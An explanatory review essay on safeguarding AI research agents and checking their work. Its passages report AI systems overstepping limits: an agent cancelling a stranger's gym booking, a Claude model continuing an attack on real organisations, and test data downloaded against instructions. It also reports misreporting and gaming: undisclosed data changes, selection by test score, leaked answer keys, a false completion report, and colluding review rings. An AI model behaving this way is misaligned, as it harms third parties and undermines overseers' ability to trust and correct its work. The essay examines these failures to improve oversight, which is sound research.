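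A log alone wouldn't stop the upload. The hospital could use it to see which file left, when, and where it went, and then notify the right patients, but the log couldn't bring the file back. If the log also records blocked requests, as Uchibeke's system does, the hospital might notice repeated upload attempts and discover the broken package.

Researchers have worried about such leaks since the early days of scientific agents. In *Prioritizing Safeguarding Over Autonomy*, Tang, Jin and colleagues (2024) listed the exposure of private patient data among the risks, though they mainly meant training data. They divided safeguarding among the user, the agent and the environment. Users would be trained and licensed, and auditors would examine usage logs. Developers would make agents more aware of risk. The environmental part covered oversight of the agent's tools and how well the agent understood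 the effects of its actions.

That proposal is now dated because it responded to agents such as ChemCrow, which were far less capable than today's. The three-way division is still useful, but Li and Zhao prioritize one part of it, control of the agent's tools, over training the model.

### A contract that covers actions and evidence

Ng and colleagues call their version of this idea a *runtime contract*, a set of conditions that software enforces while the agent works. Some conditions block dangerous actions before they happen. Others stop the agent from declaring a task finished until it has supplied evidence that a verifier can check, such as the output of a test or a citation that matches a real source.

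This could make research more reliable as well as safer. In the arithmetic study by The AI Scientist-v2, for example, a contract could have required proof that no test expression appeared in the training data. The system would then have had to fix the leak before it could submit its paper. But someone would have had to think of that requirement beforehand.

Ng and colleagues collected 52 publicly reported incidents involving agents and language models between March 2016 and January 2026 to see how often such controls might help. They judged that controls outside the model could have fully prevented 40 of the incidents and reduced the harm in 11. They classed only one as mainly a problem with the model's goals, and it involved CICERO, a Meta system that played the strategy game Diplomacy.

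Ng and colleagues asked whether outside controls could have stopped each of the 52 incidents, but not whether a better model could have. Either may have been enough in many cases, so the survey doesn't show that training matters in only one of them. The right rule is also easier to think of after an accident than before it. Ng and colleagues accept that the survey shows a recurring pattern and doesn't prove what caused each incident.

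Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI SAFETY*, reach a different result by asking where failures arise. They list ten kinds of failure in recent incidents and trace half of them at least partly to the model. The two results are compatible, because a permission rule can stop a harmful action even when the model's poor judgment led to it.

Ng and colleagues also examined 32 cases, one of them disputed, in which a system presented false or broken work as correct or complete. In eight, including a legal brief with six invented court cases, looking up a citation would have exposed the error. Checking the logs would have been enough in another eight, and test runs in seven. But such checks can come too late to prevent damage. Demanding evidence from the coding agent that deleted a database would have exposed its false report, but only an earlier barrier could have saved the data.

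Many developers already collect the necessary records but don't use them this way. Of the 12 agent systems in the audit, 11 captured tool output, but only two clearly required evidence before accepting a task as done. These were GitHub's Copilot coding agent and OSWorld, which is a benchmark rather than a product.

### Where rules run out

Rules can't anticipate every harm. Lu and Bengio describe an Australian who asked an agent running on Claude whether it could move them up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation. It tested this by removing the person at the front of the queue, which moved its user up to third. The user immediately asked the agent to undo the change, but it couldn't restore the reservation.

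A general permission to manage bookings would have allowed this cancellation. A rule against cancelling other people's bookings would have prevented it, and the gym's own software should have enforced one. But the user probably never imagined needing such a rule. The user also had no right to authorize changes to somebody else's place, so checking an action against the user's permissions isn't enough. Uchibeke acknowledges a related limit: the passport system doesn't protect against unintended side effects of actions that the rules permit.

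In the patient-data example, the agent might follow every rule and still publish a table so detailed that readers could identify someone with a rare disease. A program can reject tables with very small groups, but it is hard to list every combination of facts that might identify a person.

Strict permissions also make agents less useful. A user who doesn't yet know where a project will lead can't list everything the agent will need. If the agent has to ask for each extra permission, the work slows down, and a busy researcher may start approving requests without reading them. Li and Zhao accept that nobody has settled how to specify authority for open-ended tasks, or how many wrongly blocked actions would be acceptable.

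Ng and colleagues reply that a contract should restrict only an agent's effects, leaving it free to explore any hypothesis. The software would step in only when the agent tried to do something with consequences, such as sending a file. However, someone still has to decide which files the agent may send.

Such decisions need judgment, and OpenAI wants its models to supply some of it. In October 2026 the company revised its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI wrote in its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. The revised Spec combines firm safety boundaries with attention to an action's foreseeable consequences, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core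 Values* (2026). The Spec also explains which instructions take priority when they conflict. OpenAI is therefore trying to teach models about authority, which Li and Zhao doubt training can do reliably.

A model with good judgment might notice that a patient in the table is identifiable, or that removing a stranger from a queue is unfair, but wanting a model to have good judgment isn't enough to produce it. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the spec's new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

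### Combining the layers

Most of these arguments are compatible if no single safeguard has to do everything. The patient-data example shows how four common safeguards can cover different gaps:

| Safeguard | A problem it could catch | Its main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Model training | A permitted table that reveals a patient's identity | It can't guarantee good behaviour |
| Authorisation before action | An upload to a service the hospital hasn't approved | It misses harm that the rules allow |
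| Sandboxing | A faulty program that would damage files elsewhere | It doesn't protect the data inside |
| Later review | An analysis that left out half the patients | It can't undo a leak |

A sandbox, such as EurekAgent's sealed container, limits the damage a program can do but, unlike authorisation, doesn't judge whether each action is appropriate. An agent might have good reason to edit one patient file but not another in the same folder, and a sandbox that contains both won't distinguish between them.

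Lu and Bengio favour this kind of layering, and one of their cases shows why the model still matters. Anthropic had told agents in a security exercise that they had no internet access, but a configuration error left them connected, and they gained access to the systems of three real organisations. Better isolation would have prevented this, but once it had failed, the outcome depended on the model. One older Claude model continued even after recognising that its target was probably real, while a newer one stopped when it reached the same conclusion.

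This counts against Li and Zhao's further suggestion that a reliable outside check is a reason to remove defences from the model, since training a model to have them can make it less capable. Removal may be sensible when a defence severely impairs an agent, as SecAlign did with Mistral. It is much harder to justify when the training barely reduces capability, because the model may be the only safeguard left when a permission is wrong.

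Lu and Bengio would also add a separate model that predicts the consequences of an action before the agent takes it. In his proposed design, Scientist AI, Bengio would train this model only to make accurate predictions, with no reward for bringing about a particular outcome. The model might foresee harms that no rule covers, but its predictions could be wrong, so it wouldn't offer the certainty of a fixed rule. Formal proofs can guarantee some properties of a system however its model behaves, but Gopinath (2026) cautions in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* that they cover only specified properties, under stated assumptions.

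Extra layers help most when they fail for different reasons. If three safeguards each miss 10% of harmful actions independently, all three will miss 0.1% (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they all miss the same 10%, the second and third add nothing. A hospital's mistaken belief that an outside service is secure could defeat three safeguards at once if it leads the hospital to put the service on the approved list, open the sandbox to it and tell the model that uploads are fine.

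## The view that scientific institutions must do the checking

A good model, a sealed environment and strict permissions don't prevent every error. For example, Station's agents broke no rules when they studied subliminal learning, but their finding had a weakness that became apparent only when another researcher tried different settings. On the institutional view, this is how science normally works. Individual researchers are often wrong, but others can repeat, criticise and correct what they publish.

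Törnberg (2026) argues in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* that agents need scientific institutions too, but that the existing ones depend on facts about people. Writing a paper used to take a lot of effort, which limited how much reviewers had to read. Researchers reviewed each other's work partly because they had reputations to protect, but an operator can copy an agent or replace it under a new name. Human reviewers also bring partly independent knowledge, but agents that share a base model may share its mistakes.

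### What outsiders can inspect

Scientists can check only the work they can see. Ding and colleagues screened 125 candidate papers, admitted 35 and coded the 24 that describe runnable systems for how much they disclose. Twenty of these (83%) released their code, but only nine (38%) released the random seeds or traces needed to repeat a run. Nine reported a way of checking whether their results were new, and all nine used an automated literature search. Nine systems feed results back into their next round, and of these only CAMEO, an older system, had outside validation.

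One person did the coding. A second coder repeated it for ten systems and agreed with the first 90% of the time about what the systems had released, but only 60% of the time about novelty checks and 50% about the level of autonomy. Ding and colleagues therefore treat their figure for novelty checks as a rough indication. Even the 90% is hard to interpret, because the second coder read only abstracts, which Ding and colleagues say rarely mention code or traces. They also didn't test whether the released code still ran.

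### The checklist

Ding and colleagues turned the audit into a list of eight things that a paper about a research agent should disclose:

| Disclosure | Problem it addresses | Minimum evidence | Share of systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points where people stepped in | Hidden human work | A list of them | 88% |
| Code | Runs nobody can repeat | A repository that runs | 83% |
| Seeds or traces | Runs nobody can repeat | Files that allow a rerun | 38% |
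| Novelty check | Old results presented as new | The method and a sampled check | 38% |
| Attempts and selection | Post-hoc selection | Number of attempts and the rule for choosing | 67% |
| Source and strength of baselines | Weak comparisons | Source and tuning budget | Not measured |
| Independent reviewer | A system approving its own work | A different evaluator | Not measured |
| Preregistered hypotheses | Biased choice of problems | A dated registration | Not measured |

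The 88% for human involvement is the share of systems with at least one disclosed human intervention. The other three ran without help once started, so there may have been no intervention to disclose.

A linked code repository must include the data, scripts and software environment. A trace must record the prompts, tool calls, model and outputs, because a few chosen screenshots can leave out a failed run. A novelty check should list the literature the system searched, and someone independent should verify a sample of the results.

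Stating the number of attempts lets readers judge how much luck went into the best one. The paper should also say how much tuning the new method and the baseline each received, because a new method can easily beat a badly tuned baseline. Each claim must have a reviewer other than the system that made it.

Only five of the 24 systems, including The AI Scientist-v2, meet all five measured standards, according to the survey's codings. The leak in The AI Scientist-v2's arithmetic test could be found because its code was disclosed, but someone still had to read that code.

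### Cheap ideas and expensive tests

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes a validation bottleneck in which agents can generate hypotheses easily, but testing them is still slow and expensive. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. Before they published the answer, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, Google DeepMind's hypothesis-generating agent. Within two days it returned five possible explanations, with the team's own ranked first.

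The agent saved no time on the experiments that showed which explanation was right. The same was true when Gary Peltz at Stanford looked for existing drugs to treat liver scarring. Peltz picked two candidates and Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on living human liver cells, two of Co-Scientist's drugs helped and neither of Peltz's did. That is encouraging, but five drugs are a small sample, and drugs that work in cells may not work in patients.

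Suppose a laboratory can test 50 ideas a year. If researchers propose 100, it can test half of them, but if agents propose 10,000, it can test only one in 200. The extra ideas help only if someone can pick out the good ones without testing them. Automation can add capacity, but experiments that use cells still have to wait for them to grow. In mathematics, the proof assistant Lean makes checking faster, but Thang Luong of Google DeepMind still expects "proof indigestion", with results arriving faster than people can review them.

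Google DeepMind wants governments to pay for shared laboratories, open existing facilities to outside researchers, prepare public data for AI agents and give scientists access to those agents. The company sells AI and would benefit from some of these measures, but the case for more laboratory capacity doesn't depend on whose agents produce the ideas.

### Registering hypotheses before testing them

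In preregistration, researchers file a dated statement of their hypothesis and planned analysis before they see the results. This makes it harder to test many ideas and report only the one that seemed to work. Suppose an agent tests 20 false hypotheses, each with a 5% chance of looking true by luck. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

A reader who sees only the lucky result can't tell that there were 19 others, but a complete register would list them.

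Ding and colleagues list a shared register for AI-generated hypotheses as an open problem. A computational agent can run an experiment in minutes and file its "prediction" in the register afterwards, so readers can't rely on the filing date unless they can compare it with a trace that shows when the experiment ran. An agent could also register thousands of hypotheses, including contradictory ones, so readers would need to see everything the same operator had filed.

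Preregistration also does little about the problem that the checklist assigns to it. An agent that prefers easy, measurable questions can preregister those too.

### Making agents compete for computing time

A funding system can require agents to commit to a plan before they get the resources to carry it out. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes Research City, a population of about 10,000 agents that share one pool of computing time. A few hundred of them, called lead agents, compete for grants. A person, called the mayor, announces a topic and a budget. Each lead agent then writes either a proposal or an explanation of why the work isn't worth doing.

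Three AI judges score every proposal separately. One assesses whether the method supports the claim, another whether the work is worth the resources it needs, and the third whether the possible result justifies the risk. Lead agents whose proposals win get computing time and direct about a hundred agents each. Some lead agents are skeptics, which apply for grants to replicate or refute earlier results and never exchange messages with the agents they check.

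The mayor first asked for better ways to pretrain language models. One lab in the city reported a small gain from growing a model out of a smaller trained one, but couldn't say whether the computing used to train the smaller model should count. Another lab won a grant to rebuild the experiment with that computing included, and reported the same quality as training from scratch with about 30% less computing in total. The second lab did this check without being ordered to, which is the best evidence for the design so far.

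The result is still in doubt. The second lab had also rebuilt the training data, and its baseline differed a lot from the first lab's, so the two gains aren't directly comparable. Other labs tested the claim and disagreed, and the mayor opened a new call to settle it. No outsider has reviewed the papers. Asaria and colleagues also haven't compared their city with unorganised agents, or with agents under a central planner, given the same computing time.

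The competition also created problems. One small call drew nearly a hundred proposals, because agents can write them with almost no effort. One agent looked through the jobs on the shared computers, mistook another lab's experiment for its own earlier work and cited the results. The grant rules didn't cover who could see those jobs.

### A journal whose rules run as software

Törnberg has built MoltJournal, a journal that agents use through a software interface. Its rules are in a machine-readable file, and a public log records every decision. The main idea is that those who publish must also review. Törnberg proposes a credit system in which operators earn credits for adequate reviews and spend them to submit papers. Other participants would review the reviews to discourage careless reviewing.

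The journal judges a paper's soundness separately from its importance. It can therefore publish a careful replication or a negative result, and importance affects only how much attention the paper gets. Törnberg would draw reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and would record each reviewer's opinion before they see the others'. Publication is provisional, so later criticism can change a claim's standing.

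These rules are sensible, but Törnberg reports no results from MoltJournal and presents the rules as hypotheses to test. In the proposed experiments, similar groups of agents would work under different rules on papers with known errors, and researchers would count the errors each group caught.

There is already some evidence that rewarding reviewers can backfire. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Reviews Gate Access*, simulated conferences where reviewers compete with the authors they judge. Some reviewers belonged to rings whose members gave one another top scores. If each paper has R reviewers, drawn at random from a pool of A people including the author, and the author has m allies in the pool, then

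chance that an ally reviews the paper ≤ R × m / (A − 1)

If reviewers are assigned at random from a pool of 10,000 that includes 19 allies, a paper with four reviewers has about a 0.8% chance of getting an ally. Collusion then got only 0.24% of the ring's papers accepted. But large conferences let reviewers bid for the papers they want to review. When the simulated conference granted 30% of allies' bids, collusion got 71% of the ring's papers accepted, and a larger pool gave no protection.

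Language models behaved worse than the payoffs alone would predict. Under one set of rules, DeepSeek agents in a ring marked down outsiders' papers 75% of the time they had the chance, compared with 12% for agents outside the rings. Some of this gap remained when the researchers told ring members to count only their own acceptances. The danger is greater for an agent journal, because one operator can create 20 allies by copying an agent. Törnberg holds operators responsible instead of individual agents, which partly addresses the problem if operators can't easily take on new identities.

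### A person who answers for the work

Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, want a named human to be responsible for every paper. They distinguish causing something from being morally responsible for it. A three-year-old who breaks a plate in a shop causes the damage, but we hold the parent responsible for not watching the child. In their view, current agents are like the child because they don't understand moral duties and have no motivation of their own to follow them. They conclude that an agent can't be an author, and that its user has to supervise it, disclose what it did and deal with any problems after publication.

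Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, agrees that AI can't answer for a paper but denies that authorship requires this. Large collaborations seem to support Levy, since a physicist among thousands of authors can hardly answer for every part of a paper. Levy suggests, as one alternative, making each author responsible only for their own contribution. Resnik and colleagues reply that someone must answer if the data turn out to be false, especially if a medicine was approved because of them. This is a good reason to hold someone responsible, but that person could in principle be a guarantor who isn't listed as an author.

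A harder case is a paper for which an agent did nearly everything, so no human has done enough to count as an author. Resnik and colleagues say that people should then do more of the research, ideally from the start, and that users should treat an agent like a graduate student whose work needs correction. US rules already allow a finding of misconduct against someone who acted recklessly, and Resnik and colleagues argue that using AI without reviewing its output is reckless. They admit that punishing a scientist for an agent's fabrication would be unprecedented.

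Disclosure rules are of little use if journals don't enforce them. In *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They’re Bad*, Munger (2026), a journal editor, describes three recent requests to review papers that seemed substantially AI-written. All three journals required authors to disclose their use of AI, and in each case the disclosure was missing or incomplete. Munger complained, but none of the journals acted. Munger was judging by the writing and could be wrong about a particular paper, but the journals had no process for finding out.

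### What scientists want to check themselves

*Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, published by the research institute Ai2 in November 2026, reports on interviews with 17 natural, applied and social scientists. Many said they would gladly hand repetitive work to AI, such as processing large datasets, writing code and documenting procedures. But several check AI answers against the original publications. They worry about subtle errors in confident answers, and about tools that find only the studies that support a favoured hypothesis.

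Ai2 groups the concerns under validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. Researchers may need to know which sources an agent left out, whether it followed the method they asked for and which files it opened. A correct answer can still be unusable if the agent read confidential data without permission. Ai2 suggests turning these concerns into tests that scientists help design. For example, an agent would fail a literature review test if it overlooked contrary evidence.

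Some of the scientists also wanted to keep doing work that an agent could do. An early-career biologist limited AI use while learning skills to teach future students. Another researcher asked whether a correct result was enough if the researcher had learned nothing. The sample was small and came from people who had taken part in Ai2's earlier surveys, so it can't show how common these views are. But the biologist's concern matters for every proposal that relies on human checking, because future checkers have to learn the work.

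### Too much for people to read

The main objection is that human attention doesn't grow with the number of agents. Journals already face more submissions and fewer reviewers, according to Texas A&M's *Researchers propose two-tier system for AI-era peer review* (2026). The 2027 ICLR conference limits each author to 20 papers and requires anyone who submits three or more to review at least six. With four reviewers per paper, 20 papers by a single author would need 80 reviews, but the author would have to supply only six.

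Full traces could make the problem worse. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that agents' long logs may be illegible even to experts. It suggests storing the full record separately and giving readers a shorter version, with more detail available on request. That would save time, but readers would depend on the software that prepares the shorter version.

One reply is to let AI do more of the reviewing. In 2026 the AAAI conference added an AI review to the human ones for 22,977 papers, and *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) rates AI reviews above even strong human ones. Others want to keep people in charge. PREreview, a site for preprint reviews, expects people to write all its reviews (Sansing, 2026, *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews*). Törnberg's point about shared errors also applies here, since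 an AI reviewer may miss the mistakes that an AI research agent makes.

Another reply is to make reviewers' attention less scarce or charge for it. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Journal*, describe a new journal that pays its reviewers and publishes their names. Asaria and colleagues suggest an application fee or a limit on proposals from each lab. These measures can discourage careless submissions, but a fee high enough to deter a company with thousands of agents might also keep out a student with one good paper.

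Resnik and colleagues accept that supervision takes time and say that researchers shouldn't sacrifice accountability and rigour for efficiency. In effect, they would let agents produce only as much as people can oversee. Research City, by contrast, saves human attention by having its mayor set topics and budgets while agents do everything between the call and the first reports. By Resnik and colleagues' standard, the mayor couldn't responsibly sign those reports without first checking the work.

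## Can reviewers catch an agent's errors?

A person who takes responsibility for an agent's paper, or a referee who recommends publishing it, often sees only the finished text. The two published reviews of The AI Scientist-v2's arithmetic study missed a data leak that ruined its main test. The reviewers may not have been careless, since the test expressions were new according to the manuscript, and only the code showed otherwise. Review can therefore fail because the reviewer is poor or because the evidence isn't in the paper, and these failures need different remedies.

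### Four tests on an invented task

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested The AI Scientist-v2 and another open-source system, Agent Laboratory, for four faults that can inflate results in machine learning. They invented a task so that the base models couldn't have seen the answers in training. Each example is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule accepts or rejects it. A rule might accept a row only if it has exactly three triangles and its fourth shape is red. The systems had to develop a method that learns the rule from examples, and write a paper about the method.

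Luo and colleagues first tested whether the systems favour easy benchmarks. They offered each system 20 datasets with meaningless names, in five grades of difficulty, and asked it to choose four. When Agent Laboratory made a choice, it took the first four on the list 82% of the time, however the list was ordered. The AI Scientist-v2 chose evenly across the grades when it saw only the names. When it could also see the best previous score on each dataset, the share of its choices from the easiest grade rose from 18% to 47%. This bias doesn't look like a strategy for beating previous results, since a high score is harder to beat.

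Next, Luo and colleagues looked for data leakage. They secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data, so a program that had learned the rule perfectly would score only about 80% or 70%. A much higher score would suggest that the system had used the test labels. Neither system scored that high in any of its 20 runs. In *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, a short talk about the study, Kasirzadeh says the systems do peek at test data, but the paper reports no such case.

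In five of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist-v2 used only part of the supplied data or generated a new dataset, and in four of those it reported scores between 97% and 100%. Agent Laboratory also changed the data in two runs, and in one of them it logged faster training as the reason. Neither of its two papers mentioned the change, and The AI Scientist-v2's papers sometimes omitted it too. A reader of such a paper would see a near-perfect score on a named benchmark without knowing that the system hadn't used the full dataset.

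The third test offered two equally good measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to rows with many shapes and the other to rows with many colours. Luo and colleagues then corrupted the test data so that one measure looked worse. When the instructions listed the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it was the less favourable one. The AI Scientist-v2 often reported both measures, but in 16 of 40 runs it reported neither and substituted something else. Luo and colleagues call these choices arbitrary and found no evidence of deliberate misuse.

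The clearest fault was selection by test score. The AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory both produce several candidate experiments and use a language model to choose which to pursue or report. Luo and colleagues took sets of five candidates, ranked from best to worst on training and validation data, with test scores in the same order. The AI Scientist-v2 chose the top candidate 82% of the time and never chose the bottom one. The researchers then reversed only the order of the test scores. A selector that ignored the test data would have chosen as before, but The AI Scientist-v2 now chose the bottom candidate 49% of the time and the top one 31.5%. Agent Laboratory changed less, going from 78.5% to 43.5% for the top candidate and from 1% to 10% for the bottom one.

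It is reasonable to prefer a method that does well on new data, but using the same test score as evidence in the paper is a problem because the system picked that candidate partly for its high score. A fresh test set would fix this, and so would hiding the test scores from the selector.

### Checking the paper, or the paper with its trace

Luo and colleagues then had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, look for the four faults. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which contained it. The model received either the paper alone or the paper with its traces and code.

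| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with traces and code | False alarms, with traces and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 22% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% | 29% |
| Selection by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% | 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 30% |

Random guessing would score 50%, so the papers alone were almost useless. The traces and code helped most with leakage, which is visible in how a program splits its data. That result may slightly overstate how well the auditor would detect accidental leaks. Real leaks were rare in these projects, so Luo and colleagues planted them by altering the code and logs, and planted leaks may be easier to spot. The auditor was also a modest model from 2025. A stronger one would probably do better with the traces, but it still couldn't find information in a paper that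 omits it.

The false alarms matter as much as the accuracy. Suppose an editor checks a faultless paper for all four problems and the false alarms are independent. The chance that the paper passes every check is

0.58 × 0.78 × 0.71 × 0.73 ≈ 23%

An editor who rejected every flagged paper would therefore throw out about three quarters of the good ones. An auditor like this could help a person decide where to look, but it isn't accurate enough to decide which papers to reject.

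Luo and colleagues want journals and conferences to require traces and code with every paper by an AI scientist. Most of the systems Ding and colleagues examined would not meet that requirement.

### How unreported attempts change the odds

A simple calculation shows why it matters whether readers know about the discarded attempts. Suppose agents test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 10% are true. Each experiment has 80% power, meaning that it detects a real effect 80% of the time, and a 5% chance of finding an effect that isn't there. With one experiment per hypothesis, the positive results are

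true: 100 × 0.8 = 80

false: 900 × 0.05 = 45

So 80 of the 125 positive results, or 64%, are true. Now suppose the agents run five independent experiments on each hypothesis and report only the best:

true: 100 × (1 − 0.2^5) ≈ 100

false: 900 × (1 − 0.95^5) ≈ 204

Only about 33% of the positive results are now true. The agents find 20 more real effects but also report about 159 more false ones. Each paper correctly reports the result of a real experiment, so a referee could check every sentence and find nothing wrong.

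If readers knew the number of attempts, they could repair most of the damage by requiring a 1% false positive rate from each experiment instead of 5%. With a standard two-sided test, each experiment would then detect a real effect about 59% of the time, but five experiments per effect would still find about 99 of the 100 real effects. False positives would fall to about 44, and 69% of the positive results would be true.

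Real attempts are rarely independent. If an agent analyses the same data in five ways, the results will tend to agree, so there will be fewer extra false positives than in this example. But an agent can easily try hundreds of analyses, and it may choose each one after seeing the last, so simply counting them doesn't give the right correction. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) proposes a remedy that wouldn't work on a human analyst. Because the agent is a program, its user can reset it and replay it on resampled data. The replays show whether its choice of analysis depends on the results it sees, and the method corrects the reported p-value accordingly. A reviewer needs a working copy of the agent to do this, not just a trace.

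### A trace that someone can search

Reviewers can miss an error in a long trace even when the trace contains evidence of it. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent that saves its work in a structured tree, with the question, report and code for each step. A separate *audit agent* can search the tree, answer questions and rerun analyses.

In one test of whether auditors can catch an agent's errors, 25 of 50 claims from one of the agent's studies were altered to make the results look better. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved an F1 score of 0.965 as the auditor when it had the trace, the agent's record of its work, and 0.268 without it. F1 combines the share of errors that the auditor finds with the share of its accusations that are correct, and 1 is perfect. Auditors also did worse with the records of two other research agents, although those records usually contained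 the evidence. One alteration removed a warning that the agent had used the same validation data to choose its model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed this because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments.

Queen and colleagues then planted errors in another paper and gave human reviewers an hour to find them. Four reviewers had the paper and the code, and the other four also had the full record and the audit agent. The second group found an average of 3.5 planted errors each, compared with 0.25 in the first group. The first group reported 21 problems, but only one matched a planted error.

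This is a very small trial, and Queen and colleagues built the system they were testing. Some of the other 20 problems may also have been real. The planted errors were statements that contradicted the code or the logs, so the group with the logs had an obvious advantage. Still, the first group also had the code, and an hour with it helped them very little. A journal that asks for a code repository and passes it to a busy referee may gain little over sending the paper alone.

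The audit agent also found an error that nobody had planted. An early run of DiscoveryAgent had downloaded test data for a protein-modelling task, despite instructions not to. The audit agent identified the round in which this happened, and Queen and colleagues went back to an earlier checkpoint, blocked the download and reran the later rounds.

Good records don't remove errors by themselves. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that links each claim to its sources, code and experiments. In the paper's audit of the system's work in three areas, between 3.6% and 16.7% of the audited claims still didn't match their supporting evidence. All three comparison systems did worse.

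### Referees that run the code

The twelve-week experiment with 936 agents in 35 laboratories, in which agents sometimes corrected their own claims, also tested reviewing on a large scale. According to Maier, one laboratory founded a journal in the final week, and its agents handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) also reports on the study, in less detail.

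The journal's referees normally saw only the text. They found the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. Counting those repeated objections as mistakes, the referees were right in 17 of 32 cases, or 53%, about the same as Luo and colleagues' auditor when it had only the paper. This count is slightly unfair to the referees, because the corrected versions disclosed the limitation and a referee could reasonably still mention it. But an editor needs to know whether an author has hidden a problem, and these referees objected almost as often when the problem was disclosed as when it was hidden.

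When the journal ran out of credit with its model provider, the referees stopped working for a while, so the agent serving as editor read the code of three waiting papers instead. Within 15 minutes it found a serious problem in each. One program checked its answers by looking them up in the answer key, another gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and a third replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor warned the other agents, one of them checked its own submission, found leaked answers and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

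A guest editor also turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into programs and ran them on the papers' data. Of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major, 77 (about half) overturned the paper's headline conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones (one in five). Criticism based on the text alone was therefore useful, but the editor had to run experiments to find out which objections were decisive. An editor who ignored everything marked "minor" would have missed 24 of them.

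Agents also recomputed main findings from saved output files and reproduced every claim they tested this way. This check catches invented or miscopied numbers, but it wouldn't catch the program that replaced failures with correct answers, because the paper would match the falsified output.

A reviewer can't tell from running the code whether the paper interprets the result correctly. Of 552 abstracts that reported a null result, 68% made the basic error of treating the lack of a significant effect as proof that there was no effect. An experiment with 30% power misses a real effect 70% of the time, so failing to find one is weak evidence that none exists. In another case, agents plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service and described them as a "collapse" of self-improvement. A referee who knows some statistics can catch the null-result error from the abstract, so text-only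 review is still useful for some errors.

Times Higher Education reports that the agents' research was more rigorous than human research but much less novel. The evidence for greater rigour is weaker than this suggests. According to Maier, two Gemini models scored rigour after reading only the text, and the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. All 21 text-only AI judges tested in the study failed a simple sanity check that used papers with scrambled words.

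### AI reviewers against human experts

AI reviewing is tempting because of its low cost, even if it is imperfect. Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, was an early trial in which AI models were the lead authors of the papers and also reviewed them. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each scored all 253 complete submissions from 1 to 6. Human experts then assessed the 79 with the highest average scores, and the organisers accepted 48 papers.

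The three models scored papers very differently despite having identical instructions. GPT-5 gave an average score of 2.30 and Gemini gave 4.23. On the papers that experts also scored, GPT-5 differed from the expert by an average of 0.91 points and Gemini by 2.73. Gemini called one paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that its authors had reported only the positive results. The experts saw only papers that the models had scored highly, so the number of good papers the models rejected is unknown.

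A much simpler check was more informative. The organisers used software to search the web for every reference, and in 56% of the submissions it found no match for at least one. Some of the unmatched references may have been real but obscure publications, but the check still gives an editor a specific list to verify, and it doesn't depend on a model's opinion of the paper.

The largest comparison of AI judges with scientists concerns hypotheses, which are harder to judge than references. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked three models to rate hypotheses scientists had already rated for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. No model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any of the three measures. The scientists rated weak ideas harshly, but the models rated nearly everything somewhat above the middle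 of the scale, and encouraging them to use extreme scores hardly helped. The models also favoured hypotheses written by AI. On a nine-point scale for novelty, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave AI-written hypotheses an average of 6.67 and those written by the scientists 4.36.

These were older models, and experts don't agree perfectly with each other either. Bao and colleagues trained a small model on the scientists' preferences, and it predicted them better than one reviewer's judgment predicts another's. Newer AI judges still differ in their standards. In *InsightPro* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored the same research ideas from 11 systems, and on average Astra rated every system's ideas as more important than Opus did. Judging whether an idea is good is also different from checking whether an agent carried out a study properly.

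Two other studies compare reviews of complete papers, and AI does well in both. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. On a measure that combined correctness, significance and evidence, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% and the best human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2%. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, while the human reviewers averaged almost nine, so part of the difference may come from the AI reviewers leaving out weaker points. The AI reviewers also made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer. They often misunderstood the conventions of a specialised field, lost track of long papers or exaggerated small problems.

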